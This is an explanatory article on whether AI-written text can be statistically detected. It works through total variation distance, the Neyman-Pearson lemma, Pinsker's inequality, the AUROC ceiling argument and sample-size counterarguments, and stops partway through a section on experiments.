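# Can a detector identify one AI-written passage when AI and human writing are statistically close?

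## Background: two sources, one passage and the best possible detector

AI-text detection means working out from the text alone whether a person or a language model wrote it. A language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. Researchers disagree about whether detection can remain reliable as these models improve, and much of the disagreement is mathematical.

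In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) imagines an instructor who pastes a student's essay into a detector and reads "98% AI-generated." Schnell compares this with Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with an unseen respondent and tries to tell whether it is a machine. Turing's interrogator can follow up on a suspicious answer, but the instructor must infer how the essay was written from the finished text alone.

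Tewari (2025), in *It's starting to look like we'll never come up with a good …*, describes the usual workflow, which is to compute a score for a text and then use it to make a decision, such as whether to penalise a student. Probability theory is most useful for studying the score, and in particular for working out how good any score could be.

### Sources, passages and scores

The standard treatment replaces authors with sources, which are processes that produce text. Schnell pictures a source as a lottery over all possible passages, where a passage is the single piece of text that a detector has to judge. The human lottery gives each passage x a probability h(x), and the AI lottery gives it a probability m(x). Nearly all of these probabilities are tiny, and nobody could write down the human ones, but the arguments require only that they exist.

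This picture is greatly simplified. One model produces different distributions under different prompts and settings, and human writing varies at least as much. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, bases an argument about universities on this variation. An assessor usually does not know how a particular student writes, so the human side of the test is a family of sources, some of which may be close to the AI source. A single human source pools a population, such as all first-year students answering one essay question, and a result for the pool need not hold for every student in it. The picture also leaves out mixed authorship, such as an essay that a student drafted and a model polished.

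A detector is any rule that scores a passage and flags it as AI-written if the score reaches a threshold. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector's performance with two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of AI-written passages that the detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-written passages that it flags, which in a classroom puts honest students under suspicion. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so it is hard to judge a detector from only one of them.

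Plotting TPR against FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, equals the chance that a random AI passage scores above a random human one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no school would use, so a detector with a good AUROC may still catch very few AI passages at an FPR of 1%.

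### Total variation distance

How well any detector can do depends on how far apart the two sources are. The measure that fits the problem most directly is total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum, over all passages, of the absolute differences in probability:

TV(m, h) = ½ Σ |m(x) − h(x)|

Polyanskiy and Wu (2023) prove in their textbook *Information Theory* that TV is also the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one set of passages. A detector with a fixed threshold flags a fixed set of passages. Its TPR is the probability of that set under the AI source, and its FPR is the probability of the same set under the human source. TV is therefore the largest amount by which any detector's TPR can exceed its FPR.

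Consider the shortest possible passage, a single word, and suppose that the only words are A and B. The human source writes each with probability 0.50. The model writes A with probability 0.55 and B with probability 0.45. Then

TV = ½ (|0.55 − 0.50| + |0.45 − 0.50|) = 0.05.

The obvious detector flags A and lets B through. It flags 55% of the model's words and 50% of the human's. If the word is equally likely to come from either source, the detector is right with probability ½ × 0.55 + ½ × 0.50 = 52.5%. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time, so one such word provides very little evidence. In general, the best achievable accuracy with equal priors is (1 + TV)/2. The prior is the probability, before anyone examines the text, that it is AI-written. When the priors are unequal, Bayes' rule combines them with the evidence of the text.

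Schnell reaches the same result by counting mistakes. For each passage, the ideal detector picks the source that makes it more probable, so it is wrong whenever the passage came from the other source. With equal priors, the total error is half the overlap between the sources, which is the sum over all passages of the smaller of m(x) and h(x). In the one-word example, the overlap is 0.50 + 0.45 = 0.95 and the error is 47.5%. The overlap is zero, and TV is 1, only if the sources have no possible passage in common. That is implausible for ordinary prose, because a person could by chance write any sentence that a model writes. If so, some error is unavoidable, but the argument so far doesn't show how much.

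### The likelihood ratio and the best detector

TV describes a pair of sources, not a particular passage. A passage's likelihood ratio, m(x)/h(x), is how many times as probable the passage is under the AI source as under the human one. In the example, the ratio is 1.1 for A and 0.9 for B. A passage with a ratio of 1 is not evidence for either source.

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that the best detector sets a threshold on this ratio. In their lemma, "best" means that no detector whose FPR stays within a chosen limit has a higher TPR.

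Suppose a detector is allowed an FPR of 1%. Adding a passage x to the flagged set raises the FPR by h(x) and the true positive rate by m(x). The detector therefore catches the most AI text by flagging passages in descending order of the likelihood ratio, m(x)/h(x), until the FPR reaches 1%. Any other flagged set with the same FPR replaces some of these passages with ones that have a lower ratio, so it catches less AI text. Sometimes several passages share the same ratio, and flagging all of them would push the FPR above 1%. The version of the lemma in Polyanskiy and Wu's textbook handles this by letting the detector flag a random fraction of the group. In the one-word example, a 1% FPR allows the detector to flag one A in fifty, which catches 1.1% of the model's words.

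No working detector can compute the true ratio, because nobody knows h(x). Tewari describes two common substitutes. Some developers train a classifier on passages with known authorship. Others compute the probability that a particular model assigns to the passage and treat an unusually high value as a sign of AI writing. This second method gives only the numerator of the ratio. A stock phrase from a rental contract may be highly probable under the model, but if a lawyer is just as likely to write it, the ratio is near 1 and the phrase is almost no evidence either way.

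Better engineering can bring a practical score closer to the likelihood ratio but not past it, because, as Schnell puts it, a cruder score can lose separation between the sources but cannot create any. A theorem about the likelihood ratio therefore covers every detector that works from the same text, including those nobody has built yet.

### Le Cam's bound on the two errors

A result that Chakraborty and colleagues credit to the statistician Lucien Le Cam turns TV into a limit on error rates. A detector can go wrong by flagging a human passage, which happens at the rate FPR, or by missing an AI passage, which happens at the rate 1 − TPR. For every detector and every threshold,

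FPR + (1 − TPR) ≥ 1 − TV(m, h).

To prove the limit, let F be the set of passages that the detector flags. The two errors add up to h(F) + 1 − m(F), or 1 − [m(F) − h(F)]. TV is defined as the largest possible value of m(F) − h(F), so the sum is at least 1 − TV. Chakraborty and colleagues also show that, for any pair of sources, a detector reaches this limit exactly if it flags a passage whenever m(x) ≥ h(x), meaning that the likelihood ratio is at least 1. Kandasamy, Bai and Fu (2023) prove the same result in their lecture notes, *Hypothesis testing and Le Cam's method*, by splitting the passages according to which of two rival tests flags them. In the one-word example, the errors are 0.50 and 0.45, and their sum of 0.95 matches the limit.

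Rearranging the bound gives TPR ≤ FPR + TV, the form Garland uses. If the TV between two sources of whole essays were 0.05 and a university tolerated an FPR of 1%, no detector could catch more than 6% of the AI essays. The same inequality also implies an upper bound on AUROC.

The best detector is sure to reach the bound at a likelihood-ratio threshold of 1, but it may fall well below it at other thresholds. At an FPR of 1%, the one-word detector had a TPR of 1.1%, although the bound allowed 6%. A small TV therefore guarantees poor detection on average, but even a moderate TV may not allow good detection at the very low false positive rates that accusations require.

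### KL divergence, cross-entropy and Pinsker's inequality

TV is awkward to compute for long texts, since the sum runs over every passage that either source could produce. Researchers often turn instead to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, taken over text from the first source:

KL(h‖m) = Σ h(x) ln [h(x)/m(x)]

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the sources are identical and has no upper limit. Unlike TV, it depends on the order of the sources. Much of its appeal is that it adds up over independent draws, as Kandasamy and colleagues note, while TV does not.

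Cross-entropy is a close relative. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to human text:

CE(h, m) = −Σ h(x) ln m(x)

Cross-entropy equals KL(h‖m) plus the entropy of the human source, which measures how unpredictable human writing is in itself. Developers initially train language models by lowering cross-entropy on very large collections of text. The entropy of human writing does not depend on the model, so to the extent that the text is human, every reduction in cross-entropy lowers KL(h‖m) by the same amount.

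Pinsker's inequality connects this back to detection:

TV(m, h) ≤ √(KL/2)

The inequality holds with the sources in either order on the right-hand side. In the one-word example, KL(h‖m) is about 0.00503 nats, so the inequality limits TV to 0.0501, and the true value is 0.05. The bound is nearly exact for pairs of this kind, and Polyanskiy and Wu use one, a fair coin and a slightly biased coin, to show that the constant in the inequality cannot be improved. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) applies the inequality to text. The paper treats both detecting machine text and telling whether a text was in a model's training data as likelihood-ratio tests, and it uses a KL divergence to bound the TV, which determines the smallest possible error.

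Pinsker's inequality is uninformative once the KL divergence reaches 2 nats, because its upper bound on TV is then at least 1, and TV never exceeds 1. Kandasamy and colleagues give another bound that still holds there, which is that the two errors sum to at least ½ exp(−KL), or about 0.07 at 2 nats. Pinsker's inequality also doesn't limit how large the KL divergence can be when TV is small. If people used some rare spelling in one passage out of a thousand and the model could never produce it, KL(h‖m) would be infinite, even if the sources were otherwise so similar that TV was only 0.001.

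### Model quality, passage length and number of documents

Claims that detection is getting harder, or that it can always succeed given enough data, are often unclear about what is changing. At least three quantities can grow or shrink, and they affect detection differently.

In the arguments about convergence, a model improves when its m(x) moves closer to h(x), so TV falls for passages of any given length. A more useful model may not be better in this sense. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that a model built to help people with moderate English skills might write better than the human average, and therefore differently from it. Garland separates model quality from the diversity of human writers, because that diversity can make detection hard even if the model never improves.

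The best possible detector never does worse with a 1,000-word essay than with its first 100 words, because it can ignore the rest. Schnell adds that it may not do better either. If both sources ended every essay with the same compulsory declaration, those extra words would not help a detector tell the sources apart. Each value of TV is for passages of a particular length, and the 0.05 in the example is for one word.

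The number of documents matters when there is reason to think that they share a source. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a Twitter account, whose many posts an investigator can test together. Repeated draws from one source make it easier to tell whether that source is human or AI. Their paper uses n for the number of samples, but the samples are posts at one point and sentences at another, so it is easy to confuse a longer passage with a larger collection. The difference matters to an instructor, who can't treat a hundred essays from a hundred students as a hundred draws from one source. Garland therefore analyzes "one-shot" detection, where the university receives one document from one student for a given task.

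Chakraborty and colleagues, who hold that detection is nearly always possible, start from Le Cam's bound, as do the researchers whose claim of impossibility they dispute. The disagreement is over what the bound implies for someone in the position of Schnell's instructor. If a proof shows that the AI source converges on the human one as models improve, does it also show that no detector can judge the instructor's passage?

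## The view that detection fails as models converge on human writing

The best-known argument that detection fails as AI and human writing converge comes from Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* They prove that the statistical distance between two sources of text limits the AUROC of every possible detector, and they argue that this distance shrinks as language models improve. According to two later papers, the distance should shrink because developers train models to match human text.

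### The ceiling on AUROC

The proof begins with the rearranged form of Le Cam's bound, TPR ≤ FPR + TV, which holds at every threshold a detector might use. A TPR also can't exceed 1, so

TPR ≤ min(FPR + TV, 1).

This inequality puts a lid on the whole ROC curve. Write x for the FPR and t for the TV. The lid starts at height t when x is 0, rises in a straight line until it reaches 1 at x = 1 − t, and stays flat from there on. The AUROC can't be larger than the area under the lid. The sloping part covers an area of

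∫ (x + t) dx from 0 to 1 − t, which is (1 − t)²/2 + t(1 − t),

and the flat part adds a rectangle of width t and height 1. The sum simplifies to

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

A drawing gives the same formula without calculus. The region above the lid is a triangle in the top left corner of the unit square, with two sides of length 1 − t. Its area is (1 − t)²/2, and subtracting that from the square's area of 1 gives the formula.

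The table applies both inequalities to a few values of TV.

| TV between the sources | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible TPR at an FPR of 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

Sadasivan and colleagues suggest that a good detector should catch about 90% of AI text at an FPR of 1%. That requires a TV of at least 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89, so the two sources may overlap by no more than 11%. The argument is strongest here, because a model can defeat this standard without imitating human writing perfectly. Suppose the TV between AI essays and student essays were 0.8, which is far from convergence. A detector might then have an excellent AUROC, as high as 0.98, but no detector could catch more than 81% of the AI essays at an FPR of 1%.

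### Tightness and scope

Sadasivan and colleagues show that the bound is tight: for any human source that gives some passages zero probability, there is an AI source and a detector that reach the ceiling exactly. A ceiling that no detector could get near would be of little use. For a TV of 0.2, the AI source in their construction puts 20% of its probability on passages that people never write. It never produces the most probable human passages, which together make up 20% of human writing, and it copies the human probabilities for everything in between. The detector flags passages in order, starting with those that are least probable for a human, so it catches 20% of the AI text before flagging any human text. TPR and FPR then rise together, 0.2 apart, until the TPR reaches 1.

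No real model is built that way, and for other pairs of sources the best detector does worse than the ceiling. In the earlier example of a single word that is either A or B, the TV is 0.05 and the ceiling is 0.549, but the best detector has an AUROC of 0.525. The best detector's AUROC is always at least ½ + TV/2, because its ROC curve passes through a point where TPR exceeds FPR by the full TV, and the curve lies on or above the straight lines from that point to its two ends. If the TV is 0.2, the best possible detector therefore has an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.68.

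The theorem assumes only that the two sources are probability distributions. Critics of the early version, among them Kirchenbauer and colleagues, objected that it treated human writing as one source shared by all people. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that the human source can also be a single person, such as Barack Obama, and the AI source a model asked to imitate that person. The bound therefore still applies to an instructor who knows a student's style well, but TV now measures the distance between that student's writing and the writing of a model imitating the student. The theorem also covers clever prompts and paraphrasing tools, since each defines a new AI source. Sadasivan and colleagues found in experiments that rewriting AI passages weakened most of the detectors they tested.

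This freedom matters most when somebody wants to avoid detection. Sadasivan and colleagues concede that most public models are not designed to be stealthy, and that their ordinary output may be quite far from human writing. But an evader can choose the source. Several commercial services already promise undetectable text, and better language models give them better material. A detector that depends on a trait of a model's output, such as a side effect of how its developer trained it, may fail against a person who deliberately removes that trait. The theorem also covers watermarked text, but a watermark can raise the TV enough to bring the ceiling on AUROC close to 1.

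A more technical objection concerns how computers make random choices. A language model usually draws its tokens with a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short starting number, the seed, into a long stream of numbers that look random. With a fixed prompt and a seed of b bits, the model can produce at most 2ᵇ different passages, and a person is very unlikely to write any of them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues pointed out that the TV is then almost 1, so the theorem permits nearly perfect detection.

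Sadasivan and colleagues accept that such a detector exists in principle. It would have to recognise which passages some seed could have produced, and with a good generator no efficient program can do that unless it knows the seed. They therefore define a computational version of TV, which considers only sets of passages that an efficient program can recognise. This version exceeds the TV of a truly random model by at most a tiny ε, and the ceiling on AUROC rises by no more than ε for any efficient detector. The repair seems sound to the extent that the generator is good, meaning that no efficient program can tell its output from true randomness. Cryptographers design generators to have this property, but the proof doesn't cover generators that lack it.

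### Evidence that the distance falls as models grow

None of this shows that TV is small or shrinking. Sadasivan and colleagues ran two sets of experiments to investigate this, but in both, TV is hard to estimate because it is a sum over every possible passage. GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which gives more than 100 trillion possible sequences of only three tokens. That is far too many to estimate each one's probability from samples.

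In their first experiment, Sadasivan and colleagues replaced human text with an artificial source. They generated sequences of three tokens from a table of random transition probabilities, in which the chance of each token depends only on the token before it. They then trained small neural networks (LSTMs) of different sizes on 20,000 of these sequences. Because they had the true table and could extract the learned one from each trained network, they could exactly compute the total variation distance (TV) between the source and the network. The TV fell as the networks grew, for several vocabulary sizes and sequence lengths.

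This evidence is clear, but it comes from a favourable case. The invented source follows a simple rule that a large enough network can represent, and the network learned from samples of the same source that Sadasivan and colleagues measured it against. Human writing may not follow any rule that a model of feasible size can represent exactly, and a student's essay is hundreds of times longer than three tokens.

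In the second experiment they used real text, comparing the output of GPT-2 models of different sizes with WebText, the collection of web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. To make the estimation feasible, they mapped every token to one of five classes, or "meta-tokens", and compared the frequencies of short sequences of classes. There are only 125 such sequences of length three. For each length they tried, larger models had a lower estimated TV.

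The immediate objection is that merging tokens into classes can't raise TV and may lower it. TV is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any set of sequences. Every set of class sequences corresponds to the set of token sequences that map to it, so the largest gap over class sequences can't exceed the largest gap over token sequences, and it can be much smaller. Suppose two sources differed only in that one always wrote "big" where the other wrote "large". A single one of these words would identify the source, so TV would be 1, but if both words were in the same class, TV would be 0.

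Apart from sampling error, the GPT-2 experiment gives a lower bound on the real distance, but proving that detection must be poor requires an upper bound. The downward trend is also weaker evidence than it appears, because a larger model could match the frequencies of the five classes more closely while its choice of words within each class stayed just as distinctive. The result fits the convergence view, and a rising TV would have counted against that view, but the experiment can't show how close GPT-2's prose came to human prose. It also reveals little about today's chat models, because it compares models from a single 2019 family, and developers train chat models further after the first stage of imitating text.

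### The argument from training

More recent versions of the convergence view rest on Pinsker's inequality, which says that TV is at most √(KL/2). Ganie (2025), in *Uncertainty in Authorship*, and Silva (2026), in *AI Learned to Write Like You. Detection Is Mathematically Impossible*, make essentially the same argument. Training lowers a model's cross-entropy on human text and therefore its KL divergence from human writing. As KL divergence approaches zero, so does TV, and the best possible detection accuracy with equal priors approaches 50%.

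Suppose human passages of a certain kind have an entropy of 300 nats, and a model's cross-entropy on them is 300.02 nats. The KL divergence is then 0.02 nats, so TV is at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1. No detector can exceed 55% accuracy or an AUROC of 0.595. If further training lowers the cross-entropy to 300.0002 nats, the limit on TV falls to 0.01 and the limit on accuracy to 50.5%. Because of the square root, the KL divergence has to fall a hundredfold for the limit on TV to fall tenfold.

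This argument is appealing because it explains why convergence should happen. Sadasivan and colleagues observed a trend in small experiments, whereas Ganie and Silva identify a pressure that acts on every model trained this way. Silva also uses the argument to answer people who say they can recognise AI writing by its style, replying that style is one more statistical feature of a passage. If the whole distribution over passages is close to the human one, the distribution of any stylistic feature is at least as close, because the bound already covers detectors based on style.

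*Indistinguishable by Design*, Silva's formal version of this view, proves that a detector's best achievable advantage equals the total variation distance (TV). It also extends the impossibility result to conditional distributions, meaning the distributions of text in a given context. This brings the theory closer to the situation of an instructor, who needs to compare human and AI answers to one essay question. But the extension requires convergence in that context, which a small overall KL divergence doesn't guarantee. Suppose that the overall KL divergence is 0.005 nats and that one kind of assignment makes up a thousandth of all human text. Because this assignment has a weight of only 0.001 in the overall average, its own KL divergence could be as high as 5 nats. At that level, Pinsker's inequality places no limit on detection.

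Silva also proves that processing a text after it has been generated can't make detection easier. The proof uses the data processing inequality, which holds that passing two sources through the same process can't increase the distance between them. The merging of tokens in the GPT-2 experiment is an example. The inequality applies only when human and AI passages both go through the process, as they would if a school's software stripped the formatting from every essay. If a clumsy paraphraser turned only the AI essays into stilted English, they would be easier to detect.

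The scope of the argument depends on whether training drives the KL divergence towards zero. Ganie writes that it does so "under regularity conditions" as the model and its training data grow. For the KL divergence to vanish, some setting of the model's parameters must come arbitrarily close to the human source, and the training procedure must find it. The training text must also be a fair sample of that source, and a large sample of the web is not a fair sample of first-year essays. Ganie cites work by Chang and McCallum on the softmax bottleneck, a limitation in the final step of a language model, which converts the model's internal state into token probabilities and can't represent certain distributions over next words. He responds that better architectures keep narrowing the gap. That may well be right, but it is a forecast about engineering and doesn't follow from the theorem.

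The distribution that produces text can also differ from the one that training fits. Ganie describes the temperature setting, which makes a model's choices more varied when it is high and more predictable when it is low. Training fits the model at a temperature of 1. Text generated at another temperature comes from a different distribution, so the KL divergence achieved in training no longer applies.

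Ganie presents the limit as an analogue of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which one can't know both a particle's position and its momentum with arbitrary precision. In his version, the uncertainty about a text's content multiplied by the uncertainty about its stylistic markers can't fall below some constant. The analogy adds little to the case, because he assumes the relation and gives no way to calculate the constant, and the limit on detection follows from total variation distance and Pinsker's inequality whether or not the analogy holds.

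Silva tries to estimate how fast models converge on human writing by using scaling laws, which are empirical formulas for how a model's loss falls as it gets larger. According to Silva, the KL divergence falls in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters and published estimates of α range from 0.07 to 0.34. The limit on TV then falls in proportion to N^(−α/2). Silva concludes that the best detector's advantage over a coin toss is shrinking at a predictable rate as models grow.

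The schedule is very uncertain. With α = 0.34, doubling the size of a model lowers the limit on TV by about 11%, and halving the limit takes a model about 59 times as large. With α = 0.07, a doubling lowers the limit by 2.4%, and halving it takes a model about 400 million times as large. A few generations of models might therefore make a real difference to detection at the upper end of Silva's range, while growth in size alone would hardly matter in the foreseeable future at the lower end. We also can't work out the initial KL divergence from its rate of decline, and scaling laws usually measure loss per token, whereas the bound needs the KL divergence of the whole passage.

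Silva's essay supports the theory by citing failures of detectors in public use. ZeroGPT rated the US Constitution as 96.21% AI-generated, and OpenAI withdrew its own detection tool after it achieved what Silva calls "an abysmal 26 percent accuracy rate." These failures are good reasons to distrust those products, but they aren't evidence of convergence. A badly designed detector can fail even when AI and human writing are statistically far apart, and it can misjudge text that should be easy to attribute, such as the Constitution.

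Silva also defends the pattern of denying one thing and then asserting another, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. Silva's human examples include one from the management writer Peter Drucker: "It's not the plan that matters. It's the planning." These examples prove that the pattern can't be conclusive. But the likelihood ratio depends on how often models and people each use the pattern, so if a model used it three times as often as people do, each use would still be some evidence of AI writing.

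### Several texts from the same source

If one post or essay can't be judged, an investigator could gather many by the same author and look for a pattern. According to Silva, the best detector's advantage grows no faster than the square root of the number of texts.

The result follows from the fact that KL divergence adds up over independent draws. If one text has a KL divergence of K nats, n independent texts from the same source have a KL divergence of nK. Pinsker's inequality then gives

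TV for n texts ≤ √(nK/2) = √n × √(K/2).

The right-hand side is the limit for one text multiplied by √n, so a limit of 0.01 for one text becomes 0.1 for a hundred texts. Catching 90% of AI sources at an FPR of 1% requires a TV of 0.89, so at that one-text limit an investigator would need at least 7,921 texts. Silva writes that small differences require an "astronomically large number of samples", and that the number rises with each new generation of models.

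That description fits only when K is very small. If the limit for one text were 0.05, an investigator would need at least 317 texts and might need more. An active social media account could supply 317 in a few months. Silva says that convergence "still dominates" in the sense that, for any fixed number of texts, a detector's advantage disappears as K approaches zero. But if K stays fixed above zero, the limit rises with every additional text until it reaches 1 and no longer constrains the detector.

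Sadasivan and colleagues raise a more practical doubt about collecting texts. The calculation assumes that samples are drawn independently from a single source, but the sentences of a document depend on one another, so a detector that errs on one sentence is likely to err in the same way on the next. An instructor also cannot reasonably ask a student for several versions of an essay to test. A person who runs an automated account can mix human and AI posts, so the posts an investigator collects may not come from a single source.

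### What the theorem proves and what it assumes

The theorem holds for every detector given one passage, and it requires no assumptions about how language models work or how people write.

This view depends on TV falling far enough to make detection unreliable. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that this fall is an assumption. They find it intuitive, given what models such as GPT-4 can do, but add that "a precise analysis of this assumption is quite difficult" because the true TV is hard to estimate from a finite sample of text. In 2023 they announced an "impossibility result", while noting that detection need not become as bad as guessing. The version they published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025 contains the same theorem, but its abstract more cautiously describes "a theoretical framework" that offers insight into the challenges of detection.

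Silva's two accounts differ in a similar way. In the abstract of *Indistinguishable by Design*, Silva makes the result conditional on convergence, which he or she calls an "empirically supported assumption." In the essay for general readers, Silva presents the conclusion as inescapable for anyone who accepts that training reduces KL divergence, that KL divergence bounds TV, and that TV bounds accuracy. Those facts don't fully establish the conclusion, because KL divergence can keep falling without getting close to zero. If human writing has features that a given kind of model can't reproduce, training will lower the KL divergence only to some positive level.

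Some critics have tried to prove that convergence can't happen. Mind Matters' *AI and Human Text* (2023) uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given text. It argues that a program's output can never be more complex than the program, so any text more complex than a model must be human. This argument fails for language models as people use them, because a model makes random choices as it writes. A program that reproduced its exact output would have to store those choices too, so the output can be more complex than the model. The test also wouldn't help an instructor, since a large model takes up billions of bytes and an essay only a few thousand.

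The premise is therefore neither established nor refuted. The GPT-2 experiment gives no upper bound on the TV between real passages, and the training argument gives a useful bound only if the KL divergence of a whole passage is well below 2 nats.

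## The view that small differences add up over more text

Even if AI and human writing are close, a detector may be able to add up many small differences. Researchers who hold this view accept the ceiling on AUROC that Sadasivan and colleagues proved, but argue that it applies to a given amount of text and rises towards 1 as the text gets longer, unless the two sources are identical.

### How fast the miss rate falls

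Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020), in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, studied the effect of length before the dispute about impossibility began. They hold the FPR at a fixed level, such as 1%, and ask what share of AI texts the best detector misses when it sees n tokens. If the tokens are independent draws from one source, a standard theorem gives

miss rate ≈ exp(−n × KL(h‖m)),

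where the KL divergence is that of a single token. Statisticians call this multiplier of n the error exponent. At 0.01 nats per token, every extra 1,000 tokens divides the miss rate by about 22,000.

Better models slow the fall, because each reduction in cross-entropy lowers the exponent by the same amount. Varshney and colleagues also express this in terms of perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy, which developers use to measure how well a model predicts text. If a model's perplexity on human text improves from 20 to 18, the exponent drops by ln(20/18), or about 0.105 nats per token. The better model's output is harder to detect at any given length, but longer text can compensate as long as the KL divergence stays above zero, with half the divergence requiring twice the length.

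The formula is a poor guide to the miss rate for a text of ordinary length. In the earlier example, people write the word A half the time and the model writes it 55% of the time, so the KL divergence is 0.00503 nats. For 400 words, the formula gives a miss rate of 13%, but the best detector with an FPR of 1% misses about 63%. For 2,500 words, the formula gives three or four misses in a million, but the true rate is about 0.4%. The formula includes only the long-run rate at which the miss rate declines and omits terms that still matter at these lengths.

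Varshney and colleagues say that independence only makes detection easier, so their formula limits what is possible with real text. That isn't always true, because two sources could use each word at the same rate but arrange the words differently, and then only the dependence between words would distinguish them. For dependent text, Varshney and colleagues replace the KL divergence of one token with the long-run average divergence per token, provided that this average converges.

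### Chernoff information and the number of samples

Chakraborty and colleagues want both kinds of error to become rare. They imagine an investigator who has n independent samples, all from people or all from the model. The TV between the two possible collections is then

TV for n samples = 1 − exp(−nC + o(n)),

where o(n) stands for terms that grow more slowly than n. C is the Chernoff information, which they define as

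C = −ln [ min Σ m(x)ᵃ h(x)¹⁻ᵃ ],

with the minimum taken over all values of a from 0 to 1.

The exponential comes from a bound on the overlap between the two sources. This overlap is 1 − TV, which equals the sum of the smaller of m(x) and h(x) over all samples x. The smaller of two numbers is never larger than their weighted geometric mean, m(x)ᵃ h(x)¹⁻ᵃ, so the overlap for one sample is at most the sum in the definition of C. Probabilities of independent samples multiply, so the overlap for n samples is at most that sum raised to the nth power. Choosing the a that minimizes this sum gives an overlap of at most exp(−nC).

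C is zero only if the sources are identical, which is why Chakraborty and colleagues call detection nearly always possible. In the word example, C is about 0.00125 nats, a quarter of the KL divergence. Errors decline more slowly here than in the analysis by Varshney and colleagues because false positives must become rare along with misses, whereas Varshney and colleagues hold the FPR fixed.

Their sample-size theorem gives the number of samples for a target AUROC. When the TV for one sample is small, it is of the order of

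n ≈ (1/TV²) × ln [1/(1 − AUROC)].

The proof uses a simple detector. Some set of possible samples is more probable under the model than under the human source by exactly TV. The detector counts how many of the n samples fall in this set and compares the count with the midpoint between the counts expected from the model and from the human source. The false positive and false negative rates are each at most exp(−n × TV²/2).

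Chakraborty and colleagues state the theorem with the symbol Ω, which normally marks a minimum, but their proof shows how many samples are sufficient. The proof also assumes that the best detector reaches the AUROC ceiling. Putting the n-sample TV into the guaranteed minimum AUROC, ½ + TV/2, instead shows that (2/TV²) × ln [1/(1 − AUROC)] samples are enough, where TV is the single-sample value. For a TV of 0.05 and an AUROC of 0.99, that is about 3,700 samples.

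Halving the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human writing multiplies the number of samples needed by four. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023), a survey with several of the same authors, greatly overstates this growth by describing it as exponential in the overlap.

### Two sources with the same TV

The number of samples a detector needs grows as 1/TV² in the worst case but only as 1/TV in the best case, so two sources with the same TV can require very different amounts of text.

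If a strange character appears in 5% of the model's sentences and never in a person's, the TV for a single draw is 0.05, the same as for the choice between A and B. One appearance of the character proves that the model wrote the text, so after n draws the TV is the probability that the character has appeared at least once, 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Draws | TV, word choice | AI texts caught at an FPR of 1%, word choice | TV, model-only mark |
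| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.1% | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 3% | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 9% | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0.68 | 37% | above 0.999 |
| 2,500 | 0.99 | 99.6% | above 0.999 |

An AUROC of 0.99 takes about 1,080 draws of the word but only 77 of the mark, because people's use of the word varies by chance. After n words, the model has written about 0.05n more As than a person would on average, but a person's count typically varies by about 0.5√n, so the excess stands out only once n is well above 100. People never make the mark, so a single one identifies the model, and the first appears after 20 draws on average.

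*Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (Wu, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the total variation distance for one sample is TV, the distance for n independent samples is at least 1 − 2exp(−n × TV²/2) and at most 1 − (1 − TV)ⁿ. The mark reaches the upper limit.

The squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum of (√m(x) − √h(x))² over all possible samples x, predicts the required number of samples much better than TV does. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, explain that with equal priors this number is ln(1/error) divided by the distance, up to a constant factor. According to *Communication-constrained hypothesis testing* (2022), the squared Hellinger distance always lies between TV² and 2 × TV, and these bounds give the worst and best cases. The distance is 0.0025 for the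 word choice and 0.051 for the mark, about twenty times as much.

The rule is less reliable when the priors are unequal. Pensia and colleagues analyse a case like the mark, where an event has probability ε under one source and never happens under the other. If AI accounts are rare, on the order of 1/ε posts are enough to reduce the overall error to a tenth of the share of AI accounts, however small that share is. If human accounts are rare, the number of posts needed grows with the logarithm of their rarity, because many AI accounts would otherwise show no mark by chance and pass as human.

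Suppose an essay has 40 independent sentences, and the TV between one human sentence and one AI sentence is 0.05. The TV between whole essays would be about 0.25 if the difference resembled the word choice and 0.87 if it resembled the mark. Most differences of style are probably closer to the word choice, since nearly every word and construction typical of AI writing also appears in human writing.

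### Experiments with longer texts and pairs of texts

Chakraborty and colleagues tested their prediction on news articles from the XSum dataset and Wikipedia paragraphs from the SQuAD dataset. They gave a language model the first 50 tokens of each human text and had it write a continuation. Their main comparisons used 500 human passages from each dataset and 500 continuations by GPT-2.

They first compared how often people and GPT-2 used particular word sequences, from one to six words long. They put the estimated TV into the formula for the AUROC ceiling, which rose from 58% for single words to 97% for six-word sequences. No detector achieved these figures. The 97% figure is probably too high, because most six-word sequences occur only once in a collection of 500 passages. A plain comparison of frequencies would therefore find a large TV even between two collections by the same people.

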